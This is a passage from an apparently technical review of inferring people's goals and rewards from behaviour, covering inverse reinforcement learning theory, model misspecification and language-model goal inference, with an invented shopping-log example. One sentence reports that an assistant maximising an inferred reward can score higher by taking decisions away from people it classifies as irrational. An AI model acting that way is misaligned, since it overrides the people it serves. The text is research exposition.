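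Watching the person in a second setting doesn't help here, although it can remove much of the ambiguity when the behavioural model is known. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and all these explanations still fit. If speaking counts as an action, the observer also knows what the person would say when asked whether they regret staying up.

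Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant in this position does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the assistant must either close the app or leave it open, the wrong choice can lose 2 units of reward. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule has a lower limit.

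### Whether to prefer the simpler explanation

Countless theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. That ought to count against the degenerate explanations, which seem to need a long list of everything the person does. A description of the person's real psychology and goals might be much shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't work out this way. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose somebody has found the shortest program for any planner and reward that fit. A slightly longer program gives a degenerate explanation:

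1. Run the short program to get $p$ and $R$.
2. Apply $p$ to $R$ to get the policy π.
3. Output the planner "always follow π", with a reward of zero.

The last two steps add a fixed number of bits, $c$, however complicated the person is. If a good theory of psychology describes the behaviour compactly, the degenerate explanation can include that theory as a subroutine. Pooling data from many people doesn't help either, since the degenerate explanation can include a shared psychology and a list of individual goals.

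The result depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward, while every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as the steps above take little code. Nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary programming languages seem to qualify.

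A bigger gap is that explanations of similar complexity can have very different probabilities. A simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the wrapping takes 20 bits, a degenerate explanation could be a million times less likely than the shortest one, and the theorem would still hold. To show that degenerate explanations are more probable than the true one, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true one to be well above the minimum length. They argue for this but don't prove it.

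They argue that a true account has to separate what the person wanted from what was a mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what each person would pay but not how much of that price was error, so a true account has to add this information for every bias and every situation. People also disagree about what counts as an error. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice between gambles was rational after hearing an argument.

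All this probably would not fit into 20 bits, so the argument against the rivals of the degenerate explanations is fairly strong. It does not apply to the reversed explanation, which contains the same information as the true one with the signs changed. "Maximise" and "minimise" are about equally long in most languages, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting the program's running time, but "always follow π" runs as fast as π does. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate explanations, but others could still divide the complexity in whatever proportion the rule set.

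### How much a slightly wrong model matters

In practice, an observer assumes a model of how the person behaves and hopes that it is close enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in this model can make the inferred reward badly wrong when actions are continuous, such as choosing exactly when to put down a phone.

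A model of behaviour can be almost perfect and still lead an observer to the wrong reward function. Suppose the observer records a single bedtime, 00:47, to the nearest millisecond. According to the model, someone who loves the videos is 50 times as likely to stop at that moment as someone who wants an early night. The person wants an early night, but a strange attraction to that millisecond makes them 1,000 times as likely to stop then as the model predicts. The evidence therefore favours the early night by 20 to 1. The observer, whose model is wrong only about that millisecond, concludes that it favours love of the videos by 50 to 1.

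The theorem applies the same trick to any set of demonstrations, making the squared error in the reward parameters more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks have to affect exactly the actions that the observer recorded. Someone with this quirk would also almost never stop at 00:47.

They also prove a more encouraging result. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Let $D$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between the person's real choices and the model's predictions in the states the person visits. Then

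$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $c$ is the smallest curvature of the log-probability of an action as the reward parameters change. Suppose scrolling is worth 1 more than going to bed, and the observer assumes that β is 1. If β is really 0.8, the observer infers a difference of 0.8, so the squared error is 0.04 and $D$ is 0.0042. If β is really 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 and $D$ is 0.0010, both about a quarter of their values when β is 0.8.

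This result needs two assumptions. One is that a single reward function fits best, which is rarely true without further restrictions. The other, strong log-concavity, requires that an action that becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises never becomes more likely again as it rises further. This can fail if somebody goes to bed early when the videos bore them, and also when they like the videos so much that they save them for the weekend. Hong and colleagues give a small grid example that also breaks the assumption, in which moving up is the best action when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

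Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee can be weak. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on $D$ that is proportional to the error in the assumed discount factor, γ. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true γ of 0.89 and an assumed γ of 0.9, the limit is 3.6. A model within that limit could assign a probability of 3 per cent to an action the person always takes.

Their experiments went better than the worst case these limits allow. In simulated grids and a moon-landing game, smaller errors in the model led to smaller errors in the reward. They also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers moved the observer's model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. However, the observer only had to infer one number, the horizontal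 position of the landing pad, while an observer of an open-ended evening doesn't know which numbers to look for.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out exactly which errors each standard model can contain while the inferred reward still identifies the best policies correctly, or ranks all policies correctly.

| Assumed model | Best policies are right if the person | Order of all policies is right if the person |
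|---|---|---|
| Optimal | fits the model exactly | no guarantee, even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | takes the best actions most often, and every action sometimes | is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition | maximises causal entropy, with any α |

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for more unusual behaviour than the other models, as long as the best action is also the most frequent one. The person with weak self-control doesn't meet this condition, because on most nights they do what is worse for them.

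All these guarantees require the right discount factor, γ, and the right transition probabilities. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the error from getting these wrong on a scale from 0, when two reward functions put all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. In any task where actions affect what happens next, misjudging γ by any amount, however small, can produce an error of about 0.5.

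Suppose a person's discount factor γ is 0.91 and they like scrolling a little, with a reward of 0.5 and no after-effects. An observer who assumes γ is 0.9 could explain the same behaviour with a reward of 90.5 for scrolling and −100 for tiredness the next day, since 90.5 − 0.9 × 100 = 0.5. With the real discount factor, the total is 90.5 − 0.91 × 100 = −0.5, so an assistant using the inferred reward would put the phone away. If the observer is wrong about γ by 0.001, the same reversal needs rewards about ten times as large.

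A cap of 10 on the rewards would prevent this particular reversal. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, as long as the true reward is still among them.

Errors about transitions do similar harm, as with the link that sometimes led to an error page. The person's own beliefs about transitions also matter. Someone who overestimates the chance that the next video will be good will scroll for longer than their enjoyment justifies, and an observer who uses the true odds will overestimate how much that person enjoys good videos.

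Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the two noisy ones, is robust to small errors in the observed policy. For example, someone who scrolls on 50.1 per cent of nights and someone who scrolls on 49.9 per cent behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. On Skalse and Abate's scale, mistaking one preference for the other is the largest possible error, although both people are nearly indifferent and so would hardly mind the wrong choice.

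They criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. The objection is fair, but their own results describe the worst case and give little indication of how often it occurs. With one or two well-chosen parameters, improving the model will probably improve the inferred reward. This is much less certain with a neural network that can represent almost any reward.

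### When irrational behaviour is more informative

A biased person's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational person's, if the observer knows the bias. Someone who thinks only about the next ten minutes stays up for the videos they enjoy and leaves when they get bored, so the observer can tell which videos they like. The observer can't learn this from someone with perfect discipline, who goes to bed at eleven whatever is on.

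*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and overconfidence about their control over events. Each kind was created by changing part of the equation for action values. In small random tasks with 30 recorded steps, an observer who knew how the simulated person chose actions could infer the reward more accurately from seven of the eight kinds, at a suitable strength, than from perfectly rational behaviour.

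In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing and stayed at about 25 per cent confidence in the true reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the observer's typical confidence rose to about 50 per cent.

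The advantage depends on having the right model. When the observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the result could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did better. In one test, an observer who assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

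Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they could not check the rewards of real people. Asking them what they want would not solve this problem, because the experimenter would then need a model of how people's answers relate to their preferences.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which reward functions are plausible and what counts as roughly rational.

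Suppose that at nine o'clock the person sets a midnight limit on the video app, then overrides it at midnight. If plans made in advance reflect what people want, the override shows weak self-control. But perhaps the person set the limit to follow health advice they don't care about, and overrode it because they wanted to keep watching. The log fits both accounts, so the assumption about which choice reflects what the person wants has to come from outside the log.

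An observer can also make assumptions about how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet at poker. If she works out the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. If she judges her chances by Bob's confident manner and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants to flatter him. An observer who knew her procedure could tell which she wants, but one who looked inside her brain would still have to work out which parts represent the cards and which represent Bob.

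A mistaken assumption about the person's errors and habits could be harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an assistant designed to maximise an inferred reward can score higher by taking decisions away from people whose choices the model classifies as irrational.

Open-ended tasks make the assumptions harder to choose. For example, an observer who trusts plans made in advance would count most of the evening that ended in shipwrecks as a lapse.

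### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

An observer could instead learn how a person goes wrong by watching them in tasks where the goal is known. In 2019 Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to predict people's policies from known reward functions in small simulated tasks. For a new task, their algorithm keeps the trained network fixed and adjusts the reward until the network reproduces the observed behaviour. Another version needs no known rewards but starts by assuming that people are close to Boltzmann-rational. According to Chan and colleagues, the method improved very little on assuming Boltzmann rationality. Its designers attributed this to the network planning less reliably than an exact calculation.

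Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a model to predict reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. One network summarises several demonstrations of a task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any state. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and known rewards. The demonstrations can be clumsy, and could even be gestures, as long as they relate to the goal consistently. The method scored close to the maximum on the benchmark from Shah and Gundotra's work, and inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations in simulated robot tasks.

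Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the predictions approach the best possible ones as the training data grow. The best possible prediction may still be wrong for many people. Suppose 70 per cent of midnight scrollers in the training data enjoy scrolling, with a reward of 1.39, and 30 per cent have weak self-control, with a total reward of −1.07. If their behaviour is identical, the best prediction under squared error is the average, 0.65, and an assistant would line up another video for all of them. The proof also requires the training data to come from the same population and kinds of behaviour as later use. If the method is then used with a group in which most people regret scrolling, even the average will be wrong.

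Both methods need tasks with known rewards. Looking up a train time would qualify, but it gives a person little opportunity to drift from one interest to another, so their errors may not resemble those they make in an evening of browsing. An observer could ask people to rate their evening the next morning and use the ratings as known rewards. But a tired person may give a good evening a low rating, and correcting for that requires another model of behaviour.

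### People who are still learning

Some apparent mistakes are experiments. Somebody new to a film service may try several genres before discovering they like thrillers, and an observer who treats every choice as considered will think the person has very broad tastes.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer while the person is still learning which option is best. They first assume only that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. For example, the total loss after $T$ choices might be at most $\sqrt{T}$, or 100 after 10,000 choices. If each wrong choice loses at most 1, the observer can simply predict that the person's favourite is whatever they chose last. Over the same 10,000 choices, the predicted favourites would lose at most 101 in total.

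The rest of the reward is harder to infer. Once the person has settled on thrillers, an observer may never learn from the log whether comedies are nearly as good or much worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under this assumption alone, no method can guarantee that its average error in the full reward function will shrink to zero.

A person who never stops making Boltzmann-style mistakes reveals more about their rewards. If their estimates of the rewards become accurate over time, they will still choose comedies occasionally, and more often the closer comedies are to thrillers in reward. Their early experiments make up a shrinking share of the log, so the observer can infer the rewards, up to a constant, from how often the person chooses each genre. This again requires a known β.

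Both results also require a fixed reward function and many repetitions of the same choices. A regular viewer picks a genre hundreds of times, but the person who went from hotels to shipwrecks found the shipwreck film only once. The log of that evening would be the same whether the film revealed an interest they already had or created a new one.

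## Inferring goals that cannot be listed in advance

An observer using Bayes' rule can't infer a goal that isn't on its list of candidates. If an interest in shipwrecks isn't listed, its prior probability is zero, and it stays zero however many shipwreck pages the person opens, because Bayes' rule can only multiply the prior. The probability it should have had is divided among the listed goals. Bayesian IRL has the same limit, because its reward function has no weight for a feature that nobody included.

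*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant that infers what someone wants from their actions and instructions together. It goes through every possible goal, plan and command, which takes too much computation when there are many of them. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, avoid listing goals by treating every state as a possible goal. This suits tasks such as moving an object to a particular place, but it doesn't solve the problem for browsing, because an interest in shipwrecks is not a page that somebody can reach.

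### Proposing goals and checking them against the actions

People seem to infer goals without a list of possible ones. When a friend walks to the kitchen, an onlooker might guess that they want a snack or some tea, and if the friend opens the fridge, the snack becomes more likely. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, built a model of this and tested it on Block Words, a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer tries to guess the word before the player finishes.

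Nine to eleven blocks can spell anywhere from 150 to 800 English words. Exact Bayesian inference has to plan for every one of them, but this model keeps only a few candidates at a time. After each move, it takes four steps:

1. Propose $N$ new words, based on the letters stacked so far.
2. Simulate how a player spelling each new word would have acted from the first move onwards, and weight the word by how well this explains the real moves.
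3. Multiply the weight of each word kept from earlier by the probability of the latest move.
4. Draw $N$ words at random from the old and new ones together, with heavier words more likely to survive, and merge any duplicates.

The proposals come from statistics about which letters tend to follow one another in English, much like autocomplete on a phone. The model first tries to complete the tower the player just added to. If those letters don't look like part of a word, it checks whether the player was moving a block to get at one underneath.

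The planner then checks these quick guesses. In one example, the player puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*, which suggests "pink", but then puts *t* on top of *p*. "Pink" still fits the first three letters, but somebody spelling it would have no reason to bury the *p*. Suppose this move makes "pink" take four steps longer than the best alternative, but is one of the best moves for "link" because the *l* was under the *t*. The model uses the Boltzmann formula with costs in place of rewards, so with β = 1 a player spelling "pink" is roughly e⁻⁴, or 0.018, times as likely to make the move as one spelling "link". If "pink" had a probability of 80 per cent before the move and "link" had 20, "pink" falls to about 7 per cent.

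The weight of a newly proposed word $g$ is

$$w(g) = \frac{P(g)\,P(\text{moves so far} \mid g)}{Q(g)}$$

where $P(g)$ is the prior, based on how common the word is, and $Q(g)$ is the probability of proposing it. Dividing by $Q$ stops frequent suggestions from counting as evidence. Suppose "pink" and "link" are equally common and explain the moves equally well, but the model proposes "pink" three times as often. Each copy of "pink" then gets a third of the weight, and on average the two words come out equal. The correction can't help a word that the model never proposes.

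### How closely the model matches people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people and showed each of them eight of 16 animated games. Each animation paused at several points, and participants typed as many guesses as they liked and removed any they had given up on. A correct guess earned a smaller bonus if it was one of many.

The researchers measured how much these guesses overlapped with those of three models. For each word, they compared the probability people gave it with the probability the model gave it. The score is the sum of the smaller probabilities divided by the sum of the larger ones. Identical beliefs score 1. If one person is certain of "pink" and another is split evenly between "pink" and "link", the score is 0.33.

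| Compared with people's guesses | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Proposals checked by a planner | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact inference over every valid word | 0.31 |
| Proposals alone | 0.30–0.32 |
| Other people's guesses | 0.44 |

The differences between the models are small, and the researchers fitted the models' settings to the same participants. The result also depends on good proposals. When the model completed a random tower instead of the latest one and kept only two candidates, its score fell to 0.29, below that of exact inference.

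Individual games give better evidence that people both guess from cues and check their guesses. In games where later moves made an obvious completion irrational, people and the combined model were considerably more accurate than proposals alone. In one game with a misleading opening, people and the combined model kept favouring "atom" and "custom" after exact inference would have stopped favouring them.

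The combined model matched people's judgements, but on average it gave the true word a probability of only 15 to 18 per cent. The goals in this game also come from a dictionary, which let the researchers run exact inference for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can search a long list of goals quickly, but not that it can infer goals that cannot be listed, such as what someone wants from an evening of browsing.

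### Plans that fail

The Block Words model extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search, an algorithm that Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* to infer goals from plans that go wrong. A Boltzmann-rational person knows what every action is worth but sometimes chooses a worse one, whereas this algorithm assumes a person who can't see far ahead. This person searches for a plan until a randomly drawn search budget runs out, carries out whatever part of the plan they have, and then plans again from where they are.

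In one maze, a person who wants a blue gem uses their first key on a door that brings them closer, and then lacks the keys to go further. A perfect planner would never do this, but someone who plans only a few steps ahead might easily make this mistake. The algorithm can therefore infer the right goal from an attempt that can no longer succeed.

In another maze, the person turns back to fetch a key they need for the blue gem. Bayesian IRL treated this turn as an ordinary slip and still gave a yellow gem a high probability, while the new algorithm and human observers switched to blue. In a pilot study with eight people and ten recorded paths, the algorithm's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL.

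The tests of this algorithm gave the observer between three and 20 goals to choose from. The Block Words model can work with many more, but both methods assume that the goal never changes. If someone compares hotels for half an hour, books nothing and starts reading about harbours, both methods can only treat the switch as poor planning or the hotels as a step towards something else, even if the person has stopped wanting a hotel.

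### Reward functions written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write candidate reward functions as Python programs. The model receives demonstrations and recordings of an agent acting at random, but no description of the environment. It then writes a first set of programs that should give high scores to the demonstrated states and low scores to the others.

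An evolutionary search then improves the programs. A program's fitness is how well it separates the two groups of states, measured with the discriminator from adversarial IRL. The algorithm picks programs, favouring the fitter ones, and gives each to the language model along with some states that the program scored wrongly. The language model writes a corrected version, the algorithm keeps the best of the old and new programs, and the cycle repeats. If necessary, an agent trains on the best program for a while, which can expose loopholes, and the states it reaches join the group that should score low.

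The researchers tested GRACE on BabyAI (a collection of small grid worlds with doors, keys and balls), simulated walking robots, and the clock app on an Android phone. On all 20 BabyAI levels, eight demonstrations were enough for GRACE to find a program that scored every expert state above every random one in recordings not used in the search. It achieved the same result on the clock app with eight to twelve demonstrations per task.

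They then trained new agents on the programs. The table compares these agents' success rates on some BabyAI levels with those of agents trained on the true reward and agents trained with GAIL, an adversarial imitation method.

| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open a door in a given location | 39% | 100% | 40% |
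| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Put two balls in the right rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One reward for many tasks | 95% | 92% | 31% |

Training on GRACE's rewards sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, probably because GRACE's programs can give partial credit for progress, while the true reward is given only for success. GRACE did worse on the most complicated walking robot, where the language model had to reason about long lists of numbers, and GAIL did better with 200 demonstrations.

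The matching-door task shows that a perfect score on held-out recordings doesn't guarantee a good reward. The program only has to tell an expert from an agent that acts at random, which is easy. An agent trained to maximise the program's score may find states that neither the expert nor the random agent reached, where the program hasn't been tested. Sapora and colleagues also found programs that encoded the task incorrectly. For the two doors, the language model often wrote programs that left out the order in which the agent had to open them. For the two balls, its programs sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both, wherever they landed.

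The demonstrations also contained more information about the goal than an ordinary log would. A BabyAI episode ends when the agent succeeds, and the researchers counted only the last state of each demonstration as good, so the good states were those in which the agent had reached the goal. When one program had to cover many tasks, it could also read the written instruction for each. A browsing log does not end with such a success and has no written instruction.

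An advantage of code is that people can read it. The published program for setting a timer gives the maximum score as soon as the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer hasn't started, and the code includes a comment about this. Someone who wanted the timer to run could change that line. The same flaw in a neural network would be much harder to find.

### Goals inferred from conversation

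A goal can also be a sentence in plain English. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents GOOD, a method that keeps a list of such goals and updates it as the user talks. To measure how well a goal explains a remark, GOOD prompts a language model to play a person with that goal and reads off the probability the model assigns to the remark. Someone who wants cocoa, for example, is more likely to say "I'd like something sweet" than someone who wants noodles.

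The list also includes an imaginary person with no stated goal. Suppose the other candidates are cocoa and noodles, and the user asks for something refreshing. With invented numbers, the probability of this remark might be 0.001 for cocoa, 0.0005 for noodles and 0.01 for the person with no stated goal. If all three were equally likely beforehand, the person with no stated goal now has a probability of 87 per cent. This suggests the list is missing the user's goal, so GOOD uses the language model to propose new goals. Without the imaginary person on the list, the observer would have been 67 per cent confident in cocoa.

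Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on shopping and household tasks, with a language model playing the users. Human raters preferred its results to those of a version that chose goals by simply prompting a language model. They did not rate GOOD significantly higher than a version that kept no list of goals and worked from the whole conversation.

In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), Ma, Qu and colleagues extend the method to users who have several goals at once and change them along the way. A user might start by wanting cake ingredients, then ask for a vanilla cake for 12, and later add that it must contain no dairy. The researchers also tested ranking candidate goals separately from proposing them, using 30 multiple-choice questions whose answers stood in for goals. When the list included the right answer, comparing candidates in pairs found it every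 time. When the language model had to produce ten candidates itself, the top one was right only a third of the time, and other methods did about as badly. The gap suggests that proposing the right goal is harder than recognising it, though some of the questions may just have been hard.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine conversation with actions. In their simulations, a cook mentions preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast" and starts cooking, and a robot has to infer the dish without a list of recipes. A language model proposes possible dishes and rescores them after each step. The robot asks a question when

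$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) > C(t)\log n$$

The left side is the entropy of the robot's beliefs, $n$ is the number of candidate dishes, and $C(t)$ is the penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls. The entropy can't be more than $\log n$, so the robot asks when its uncertainty, as a share of the maximum, exceeds $C(t)$. It chooses the question it expects to reduce the uncertainty most. For example, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled separates oatmeal from a parfait.

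Across 967 simulated sessions in which the robot asked no questions, the right dish was in its top three on 98 per cent of steps but ranked first on only 57.5 per cent, because the cook's actions and stated preferences often fitted another dish equally well. When the robot asked about two questions per session, the right dish ranked first on 75 or 79 per cent of steps, depending on the language model. The dishes were familiar ones, such as pasta and smoothies, and the cook knew from the start which one they were making. Someone browsing the web for an evening may not yet know what they want, and a question about shipwrecks could give them the idea.

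### Language models that write the planner's world

Checking a goal with a planner requires a formal description of the environment, which researchers usually write by hand. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write this description. The language model uses instructions and pictures to produce the rules of the environment and a model of the person, including their possible goals and beliefs. An extended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search then does the inference.

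In one test, people and programs had to infer which food a student wanted from the student's walk around a campus looking for a food truck. The full system's answers correlated at 0.75 with people's judgements. The correlation fell to 0.19 when the same language model wrote the same description but also did the inference. For OpenAI's o3 alone, it was 0.45.

On most of the maze tasks, o3 did about as well as the full system. It did worse when the instructions said that a key could open several doors, with a correlation of 0.52 compared with the full system's 0.75. More recent models may do better unaided. The full system also had help, because the researchers told it which actions were possible and used grid environments.

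*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to write hypotheses about a person's preferences and inverse planning to weigh them against the person's actions. In its example, Carol wants to book a restaurant for Alice's birthday but doesn't know what Alice likes. The language model wrote 20 hypotheses about Alice's tastes, and inverse planning ranked Alice's true preferences highest. Without inverse planning, the language model gave a combined probability of 62 per cent to three hypotheses in which Alice prefers plain or comfort food.

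### When two descriptions fit equally well

The birthday example shows how patterns in a language model's training text can take the place of evidence. Language models are likely to suggest the motives that people usually write about. In Block Words, dividing by $Q$ corrects for suggesting some goals more often than others. This correction is much harder for goals in English, because one goal can have countless wordings. Neither GOOD nor the cooking robot makes such a correction. The same patterns can also affect the prior and the scores for how well each goal fits.

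Suppose a language model generates two explanations for why the person ended the evening reading about shipwrecks. They may have been curious about ships, or they may have been putting off booking the hotel. Both explanations predict that they would leave the hotel pages and read something absorbing. If both give every click the same probability, the log doesn't change the odds between them. If the model initially assigns avoidance four times the probability of curiosity, it will still assign avoidance 80 per cent at the end, and that figure contains no information about this person.

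A more detailed description of the goal doesn't improve the inference. "Putting off the booking because they secretly dread the trip" predicts the same clicks as "putting off the booking", and it can't be more probable, since it is true only when the shorter description is also true.

To separate the two explanations, the observer needs a situation where they predict different behaviour, such as an evening when the person has nothing to put off. Suppose a curious person would then open an article about ships with probability 0.6, and a person who had only been avoiding the booking would do so with probability 0.1. If the person opens one on three evenings out of three, the evidence favours curiosity by 6³, or 216, to 1. If the odds were 4 to 1 against curiosity before those evenings, they are 54 to 1 in favour afterwards.

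The observer has to fix these probabilities before seeing the clicks, because a language model can make almost any click fit either explanation afterwards. Running the system on an empty log and on other people's logs is also a useful check. If much the same goals rank highest each time, they probably reflect the language model's prior more than anyone's behaviour.

Rewards written as code raise the same problem. If every demonstration opens the two doors in the right order, a program that checks the order and one that ignores it both fit the demonstrations perfectly. Adding a recording of someone opening the doors in the wrong order, marked as a failure, rules out the program that ignores the order. In BabyAI, the rules of the level determine whether an attempt has failed, but only the person who spent an evening browsing could judge whether the evening was a failure, and they might not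 be sure.

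## Working through a case: web browsing

The log below, from a person looking at kettles in an online shop, is invented, and so are all the probabilities attached to it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:40:00 | opens a news article |
| 20:02:10 | searches a shop's website for kettles |
| 20:02:35 | opens the page for kettle A |
| 20:06:50 | opens the page for kettle B |
| 20:07:15 | goes back to the results and sorts them by price |
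| 20:07:40 | closes the tab |

### Cutting the log into sessions

An observer usually starts a new session when the gap between two events exceeds some limit. A 30-minute limit puts the news article and the kettles in one session. A 30-second limit splits the shopping in two because the person spent four minutes on the first kettle's page, and the observer no longer knows that kettle B was the second product the person looked at.

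Elsaghbini, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing*, tried time limits from 2 to 120 seconds for predicting which website a person would visit next, and settled on 30. For identifying who was browsing, they chose 2 seconds, so short that some sessions may be a single page loading its parts. They chose each limit to suit its task, and neither marks where one goal ends and another begins.

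A time limit can't separate goals that a person pursues at the same time. *ITO* (Hu, Sumpter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of logs from over 50 million users, which found that people usually browsed several pages in parallel. The paper's browser extension, Ito, sorts tabs by purpose as the person browses. For most new pages, a language model receives the title, the address, the pages visited recently, the existing groups and any corrections the user has made. The model then leaves the page where it is, moves it, starts a new group or renames one. Twelve people tried Ito on assigned tasks and rated how easily they could tell which tabs belonged to which task. The median rating was 6 out of 6, compared with 3 for Chrome's manual groups. The ratings show that the groups made sense to people, though the researchers had supplied the goals.

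A goal can also last longer than one session. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, traced the history of 180 purchases and similar events on Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform. More than 60 per cent depended on cues from over three days earlier, and one purchase came 12 days after the search that began it. A language model picked out the cues and people checked them. Working backwards from a purchase probably makes some earlier clicks look more purposeful than they were, but it is unlikely that most of these purchases began and ended in one sitting.

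For the kettles, the five events from 20:02:10 onwards make a reasonable session, since they concern one product at one shop.

### States, goals and scores

The name of the website is too coarse a state, because a buyer and an idle visitor would both be "at the shop". In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept a simplified copy of each page's code, with the text, lists and buttons a shopper could see. A smaller description is enough for this example: the type of page, how many product pages the person has opened, the sort order and whether there is anything in the basket.

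The observer writes down three possible goals: to buy a kettle, to learn about kettles, and to pass the time. The algorithms that propose goals could also suggest candidates. The prior probabilities are for someone who has searched for kettles and opened one product page. As in Bayesian IRL, after each later event the observer multiplies each goal's probability by the probability of that event under the goal.

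| | Buy | Learn | Pass the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Opens a second product page | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sorts by price | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Leaves without buying | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Product of the column | 0.0600 | 0.0084 | 0.0024 |
| Share of the total | 85% | 12% | 3% |

The probability that the person is a buyer rises to 57 per cent after the second product page and 89 per cent after the sort, then falls to 85 per cent when the person leaves. Most of the evidence comes from the sort, which a buyer is five times as likely to do as a learner. Leaving changes the probability little because buyers often leave too.

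Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the events are independent once the goal is known, which is doubtful. For example, a buyer who opened a second page because the first kettle cost too much is more likely than other buyers to sort by price.

### A goal missing from the list

Suppose some visitors are collecting prices for a report. The observer gives this goal a prior of 0.1 and scales the other three priors down to 0.36, 0.36 and 0.18. Someone collecting prices opens a second product page with probability 0.6, sorts by price with probability 0.5 and leaves without buying with probability 0.9.

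| | Buy | Learn | Pass the time | Collect prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three goals | 85% | 12% | 3% | not listed |
| Four goals | 60% | 8% | 2% | 30% |

Only the list of goals differs between the two calculations, and nothing in the first showed that a goal was missing. The observed events have a total probability of 0.071 under the three-goal list and 0.091 under the four-goal list, which is only 1.3 times as much. An omitted goal is hardest to notice when it predicts nearly the same clicks as a listed one, because the listed goal already seems to explain them.

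Whether the omission matters depends on what an assistant does next. A table of kettle prices would suit both the buyer and the person writing the report, who together account for about 90 per cent of the probability, but a notice about a discount ending at midnight would suit only the buyer.

An observer could tell the two apart with a longer log. Suppose a buyer who leaves has a 0.3 probability of returning to buy within a week, and a person collecting prices has a 0.01 probability of doing so. If a purchase follows three days later, the odds that the person was a buyer rise from 2:1 to 60:1. An observer who treats each session separately never makes that update.

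### Signals with two meanings

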